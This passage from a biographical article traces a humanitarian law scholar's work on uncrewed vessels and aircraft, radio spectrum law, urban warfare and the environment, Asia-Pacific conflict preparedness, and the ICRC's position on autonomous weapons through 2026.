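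The text more plainly supports the strict reading, but that reading is not entirely consistent. If command can be exercised from shore, a disciplined crew might work from shore too, and it would still serve the original aim of keeping private raiders out of naval war. That argument gives little support for counting a vessel with no crew anywhere as a warship, so the 2022 article's test of the commander's intent cannot by itself make a fully autonomous vessel a warship. Aircraft can meet the crew requirement more easily, because the HPCR Manual accepts a crew that has only programmed the craft.

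A state may attack with a sea drone that counts as a weapon, just as it may fire a torpedo, so Ukraine loses little if its drones are not warships. The classification matters more for patrol craft, because a weapon has no right of innocent passage through another state's waters. The Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force* reports that uncrewed boats called Bluebottles already patrol the country's northern waters, so Australia has a practical interest in the question.

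### Autonomous aircraft and Australian rules

Massingham wrote about aircraft mostly on her own. *Radio silence* (2020) is about why communication matters for autonomous military aircraft in peacetime and in war. One reason, according to the group's explainer, is that a military aircraft must be able to obey an order to land, so designers must consider whether an aircraft with no pilot could receive the order and act on it.

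*Navigating to autonomy* (2021) deals with the legal questions the Australian military faces in using autonomous aircraft. Massingham explained several of them to a wider audience that year in the Lowy Institute's *The law when putting autonomous military platforms on a shopping list*. She pointed out that Australia's defence aviation rules excluded autonomous aircraft altogether. A qualified remote pilot had to control any uncrewed aircraft and be able to intervene at "all stages of the flight".

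She cited Euro Hawk as a warning. This German surveillance drone cost nearly US$800 million and ended up in a museum without ever entering service, partly because it lacked the equipment to detect and avoid other aircraft and so could not get clearance to fly in European airspace. She wanted designers to account for such rules from the start. She acknowledged that the Australian rule on remote pilots is a weaker barrier, because the authorities update the regulations every six months and could easily remove it.

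Three months later she wrote for The Conversation about the Loyal Wingman, an uncrewed aircraft that Boeing planned to build in Queensland and that Australia now calls the Ghost Bat. It had flown a preprogrammed route with human oversight in March 2021, but Boeing intended it to complete flights using AI. Massingham (2021), in *Boeing to build AI military aircraft in Australia*, asked what would happen once such aircraft left remote test ranges. They might start a bushfire, or their sensors might collect personal data, and the defence force could then have to report privacy breaches or pay compensation for them. She noted that the military is exempt from many ordinary rules, and that a recent federal review of aircraft noise had left out military drones.

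She argued that the law keeps pace with technology, citing as an example an Australian court's ruling that an AI system could be an inventor on a patent application. An appeal court reversed that ruling in April 2022, but the reversal does not affect her main point, that such a large change of policy needed public discussion even if the legal amendment was simple.

She also worked on the group's Law and the Future of War podcast. She interviewed Jason Scholz and Simon Ng in the episode *The Future of Military Technology* and explained weapons law in another.

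### Radio frequencies and computer networks

Uncrewed craft often need radio to communicate with their units and with each other, and they compete with other users for frequencies. Governments usually reserve each band for one user for years, even if that user is silent most of the time. In *Automation of the Spectrum, Automation and the Spectrum*, Massingham (2021) looked at systems that would find unused frequencies and share them out automatically. One of her examples was an Australian project of the centre that funded her research, a connection she disclosed.

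Massingham found a legal obstacle to systems that share out radio frequencies. These systems have to monitor who is using the frequencies, but Australian law prohibits intercepting communications that pass over a telecommunications system. The ban may cover data about when and where a call took place, even if nobody records the conversation. The law excludes some purely radio-based services but has no exemption for managing the spectrum. New Zealand's defence force, by contrast, is generally exempt when it acts to protect the country's interests. She suggested that lawmakers could create an exemption, subject to constitutional and human rights limits.

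International rules on radio interference are weak for armed forces. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio use, leaves states "their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations" and asks them to prevent harmful interference only "so far as possible". In 2010 its members condemned Israel's interference with Lebanese telecommunications but did little more than ask for monitoring and a report. States had never used the union's arbitration procedure.

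In wartime, radio frequencies are hard to protect because many rules of IHL apply to attacks on objects, and a frequency may not be an object. Massingham left that question open and relied on the duty in Additional Protocol I to take "constant care" to spare civilians, which covers all military operations, not only attacks. An operation that blocked the frequencies an ambulance service needs would be hard to defend under that duty, even if it damaged nothing physical. This is a good way around the problem, although commanders must still decide for themselves how much disruption is too much.

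She and McKenzie examined precautions against military operations on digital infrastructure in *Taking care against the computer* (2021). The group still lists an earlier version of the title, which refers to operations by automated computer systems that run on AI. IHL places duties on both the attacker and the side under attack. In her article on radio, Massingham makes the related point that armed forces should keep their use of the spectrum separate from civilian activity. That is difficult when soldiers and civilians share frequencies or cables.

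### Who answers when something goes wrong?

In *Testing knowledge*, a chapter on weapons reviews and international criminal trials written with McKenzie, Massingham returned to the question of responsibility for a computer's mistakes. A weapons review could matter at trial because a court usually has to establish what the accused knew or intended before it convicts, and the tests behind the review may show how people expected the weapon to behave. Prosecutors would first have to obtain the review, though, and it may be unpublished.

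She and Stephens looked to space law for lessons about accountability where the law is uncertain and private companies are involved. The comparison is useful because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states internationally responsible for what their companies do in space. A similar rule for autonomous systems would at least give victims a government to complain to, whichever contractor wrote the software, but it would not determine which individual, if any, is criminally responsible.

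In 2023 she and McKenzie published her last paper from this period, about what its title calls "the legal dangers of working together" at sea under AUKUS. They had presented related work in Brisbane in May 2022, on the three countries' joint development and use of autonomous maritime technology. As with cluster munitions, allies may operate side by side under different rules. The United States is willing to call an uncrewed vessel a warship, while Australia uses the looser term "naval vessel", so the two could send the same craft into the same waters and disagree about its legal rights.

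## What has she done since leaving the university in 2022?

Massingham went back to the Red Cross. She was a policy adviser at the ICRC in Geneva in 2022 and 2023 and its regional legal adviser for the Pacific in 2025. Late that year she rejoined the Australian Red Cross IHL team. In these posts she wrote about the environmental damage that fighting in cities causes and about what governments in the Asia-Pacific should arrange before a large war.

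She worked in Geneva as War in Cities Policy Adviser in the Arms and Conduct of Hostilities Unit of the ICRC's legal division. Neither her University of Queensland profile nor her ICRC author page lists a post for 2024. She has kept a link with the university as associate adviser on a doctoral thesis about the African Union's approach to international law.

Several websites have outdated information about her. The bookseller Abbey's still lists her as a Senior Research Fellow at the University of Queensland, an older page on the university's site places her in Geneva, and the ICRC's author page lists her in the Pacific job. The university's current profile is the newest source and the only one of these that records her return to Australian Red Cross. In July 2026 it showed no later move.

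Australian Red Cross says the IHL team's priorities include eliminating nuclear weapons and making sure that new military technology complies with IHL, both of which she covered in her thesis.

### Fighting in cities and the natural environment

In *War in cities*, Massingham, Almila and Piret (2023) asked how armed forces can protect the natural environment when they fight in urban areas. Elina Almila was a legal adviser at the Finnish Red Cross, and Mathilde Piret was a former legal adviser at the ICRC. They wrote in their own names rather than on behalf of any institution. They used the ICRC's broad definition of the natural environment, which includes farmland, livestock and drinking water as well as wild places.

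Urban warfare affects around 50 million people. Bombs harm the environment directly, for example by destroying vegetation, but much of the harm comes from what buildings and factories contain. The conflict in Iraq between 2014 and 2017 left an estimated 55 million tons of debris, and such rubble may contain asbestos, household chemicals and medical waste. In 2017 shelling hit a building in Ukraine that held over 7,000 kilograms of chlorine gas. No container broke, but experts said that if a single 900-kilogram container had ruptured, it would have killed anyone within 200 metres. In 1999 NATO air strikes on oil refineries at Pančevo, near Belgrade, poisoned the air, soil and water.

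Damage also spreads through a city's services. Sewage treatment depends on electricity, so an attack on the power network can release untreated waste into rivers and groundwater. People who flee the fighting further strain the places they reach. Abidjan's population reportedly doubled during a decade of conflict in Côte d'Ivoire, while investment in water and wastewater plants fell behind.

Two articles of Additional Protocol I deal specifically with the environment. They prohibit ways of fighting likely to cause it "widespread, long-term and severe damage", and the damage must meet all three conditions. The ICRC takes "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-term" to mean years, possibly ten to thirty. Nikoloz Mosidze has objected that most of the world's cities are smaller than that, so the rule can hardly ever apply to them.

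Massingham and her co-authors accept that this is likely to be true in many cases, but reply that water systems carry pollution beyond the city boundary, so an attack on a small area can still cause damage on the required scale. The rule therefore has some role in cities, but it would prohibit an attack only if the commander foresaw pollution across hundreds of square kilometres. Some states also persistently object to treating the rule as customary law.

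The ordinary rules on attacks are more useful. Each part of the natural environment is a civilian object unless it becomes a military objective, so distinction, proportionality and precaution all protect it. Karen Hulme argued in 2010 that this civilian status had done more for the environment than any rule written for it, and the article makes the same argument about cities. Commanders must also consider foreseeable indirect effects, such as sewage spills after a power cut. These rules apply however small the affected area is. They don't specify how much a polluted aquifer should count against a military advantage, but proportionality is just as vague about other kinds of civilian harm.

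Rules on particular weapons and targets provide further protection. An Article 36 review should consider what a weapon would do to the environment, including in built-up areas. The article says that any use of nuclear weapons in urban areas would be illegal, a narrower claim than the one in Massingham's thesis, where she could foresee no lawful use at all. It also cites the Kampala Convention, the subject of the report she drafted in 2019, because the treaty obliges African states to guard against environmental degradation where displaced people live.

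The three looked for military doctrine with explicit instructions to protect the natural environment during urban warfare but found no clear example. NATO's targeting doctrine allows environmental concerns to restrict an attack on an otherwise valid target. The United States, Finland and Sweden have a joint environmental guidebook for military operations, but it does not cover cities separately. An American army manual treats natural terrain in cities as a resource for American troops or a threat if the enemy uses it.

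They recommend that doctrine on urban warfare cover environmental protection, and that environmental guidance cover problems specific to cities. They also cite a 2020 report by a British defence laboratory, which suggested that environmental specialists could support operations much as legal advisers do. According to that report, soldiers might routinely need breathing apparatus in a contaminated city, so armies have their own reasons to limit the damage.

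Another proposal is to designate protected zones in or beside cities, such as Nairobi National Park and Table Mountain National Park, which adjoins Cape Town. This idea needs more work, because an army would want to hold a mountain overlooking a city, and the article does not explain how to keep both sides off it.

The authors want unexploded weapons and toxic rubble to be cleared after the fighting without causing new pollution. Their model is Mosul, where the UN Environment Programme worked with the city authorities from 2017 and announced in 2022 that it was handing over a debris recycling centre. The ICRC's *War in cities*, a short publication with almost the same title, also makes the basic point that harming a city's ecosystems harms its residents.

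### Preparing for war in the Asia-Pacific

Her next major piece, *Complying with IHL in large-scale conflict* (Krishnan and Massingham, 2025), came out on the ICRC's blog on 4 September 2025. She wrote it with Ansha Krishnan, a fellow legal adviser in the ICRC's Pacific delegation. They considered what a major war in the Asia-Pacific would require of the states fighting it and of their neighbours. In keeping with the ICRC's neutrality, they did not name the countries that might fight.

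Many of the practical difficulties come from distance. The Pacific covers about a third of the earth's surface, and outlying islands that may once have fed themselves now rely on supplies brought by sea. Naval warfare could cut off those supplies even if nobody attacked the islands. The region also depends on submarine cables that carry both military and civilian traffic, and an attack on them could have catastrophic effects far from the battle.

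Coalitions would have to decide what to do with prisoners. Many of the region's armed forces have served in multinational operations, but mostly not in wars between states, where different rules on detention apply. Krishnan and Massingham imagine several partners capturing large numbers of enemy combatants at sea and transferring them to one another. The partners would need to agree on who controls each detainee and how to check that the receiving country will not violate that person's fundamental rights. They would also need suitable places to bring prisoners ashore, because captives may have to reach land quickly to receive their legal protections.

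A rescue could draw in a neutral state. If its port is the only one near the fighting where a warship can land wounded and shipwrecked sailors, the neutral state might have to treat them while also making sure that they, and the warship's crew, do not rejoin the war. The authors then ask readers to imagine this with vast numbers of casualties. They want neutral governments to have doctrine, training and procedures ready for search and rescue, medical evacuation and internment.

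Neutral states also have duties towards relief supplies, a subject Massingham had covered in a 2020 book chapter with Kelisiana Thynne. Once an impartial relief operation has the necessary agreement, all states must let it through quickly, though they may control how it passes. The post suggests settling visas, taxes, customs rules, landing sites and arrangements for ICRC visits to prisoners in advance.

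These duties are easier to defend than the general duty to ensure respect. The Conventions and Additional Protocol I state what outside countries must do about shipwrecked sailors and relief supplies, so a government can accept these duties without agreeing with Massingham over Kalshoven. The post is less helpful on detention at sea, where it mostly lists questions for coalition partners and refers them to an earlier article in the series for the preparations.

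### The briefing in Fiji

Soon after her appointment to the Pacific post, Massingham briefed journalists in Suva, Fiji. Their questions included Fiji's approach to a United Nations resolution calling for a humanitarian truce in Gaza. The Fiji Times' *Respect for international humanitarian law* quotes her as saying that specific contexts are "always tricky". She said there was "no definitive legal breach", but that Common Article 1 obliged Fiji, like every state, to contribute to conditions that support IHL.

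This fits her view of the article as a duty of due diligence, but she was more cautious than in her thesis, where she had accused Australia of a breach over nuclear weapons. Her change of job may explain the difference. She told the journalists that the ICRC does not take sides and holds confidential talks with all parties to a conflict so that it can reach people who need help. She said about 120 million people live under the control of non-state armed groups. What is said in the talks stays secret even during war crimes trials, because international courts cannot compel the ICRC to give evidence.

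The Fiji Times' *Maintaining human dignity during conflict* reports that she also explained why the laws of war matter in a region mostly at peace. The Pacific has had coups and unrest, not all of it serious enough to count as armed conflict, and "it could happen again". Fiji sends soldiers on peacekeeping missions and must train them in IHL. The region also has 16 votes at the United Nations, counting Australia and New Zealand, and has strongly supported treaties that prohibit certain weapons.

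She used the example of a bridge between two military bases to show why targeting decisions are difficult. The bridge may be a lawful target, but if it also connects a community to a hospital, destroying it could be devastating for civilians. The example applies the urban warfare article's reasoning that the indirect effects of an attack can matter more than the immediate damage.

### The ICRC's position on autonomous weapons

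When Massingham joined the arms unit in 2022, the ICRC's position on autonomous weapons dated from 12 May 2021. It recommended new binding rules, because someone who activates such a weapon does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where it will strike. The ICRC wanted states to prohibit two kinds:

- **Unpredictable weapons**, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
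- **Anti-personnel weapons**, meaning those designed or used to apply force against people.

It wanted limits on all the others, including what they could attack, where they could operate and for how long. Human supervisors would also have to be able to step in and switch them off.

The first ban would partly restate the existing rule against indiscriminate weapons, while the second would be a new rule. In their 2025 post, Massingham and Krishnan say only that the "legality and appropriateness" of these weapons presents challenges. They refer to the ICRC's position in a footnote, but this does not show that Massingham shares it.

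In October 2023 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on states to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, as Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports. By August 2026, Massingham had left the ICRC and formal negotiations had not started. A group of government experts had produced a draft text under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and other arms. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations but asked for two additions.

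One addition was the ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The ICRC found it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which they would not pose a serious risk to civilians, or to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also feared that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them. The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank is much less likely to change status than a bus carrying troops, which may be a lawful target for a while but could be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

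So the organisation was still asking for much the same rules as in 2021, but more urgently. It did not want to ban every autonomous weapon, as one of its officials stressed to Al-Monitor (2026) that August.

States met in Geneva in November 2026 to review the convention but did not agree to negotiate a treaty. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that most favoured a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that talks will continue until 2028. On 24 November, three days after the meeting ended, Spoljaric presented the ICRC's case for human control over warfare to the UN Security Council (*No weapon, technology or method of war*, 2026).
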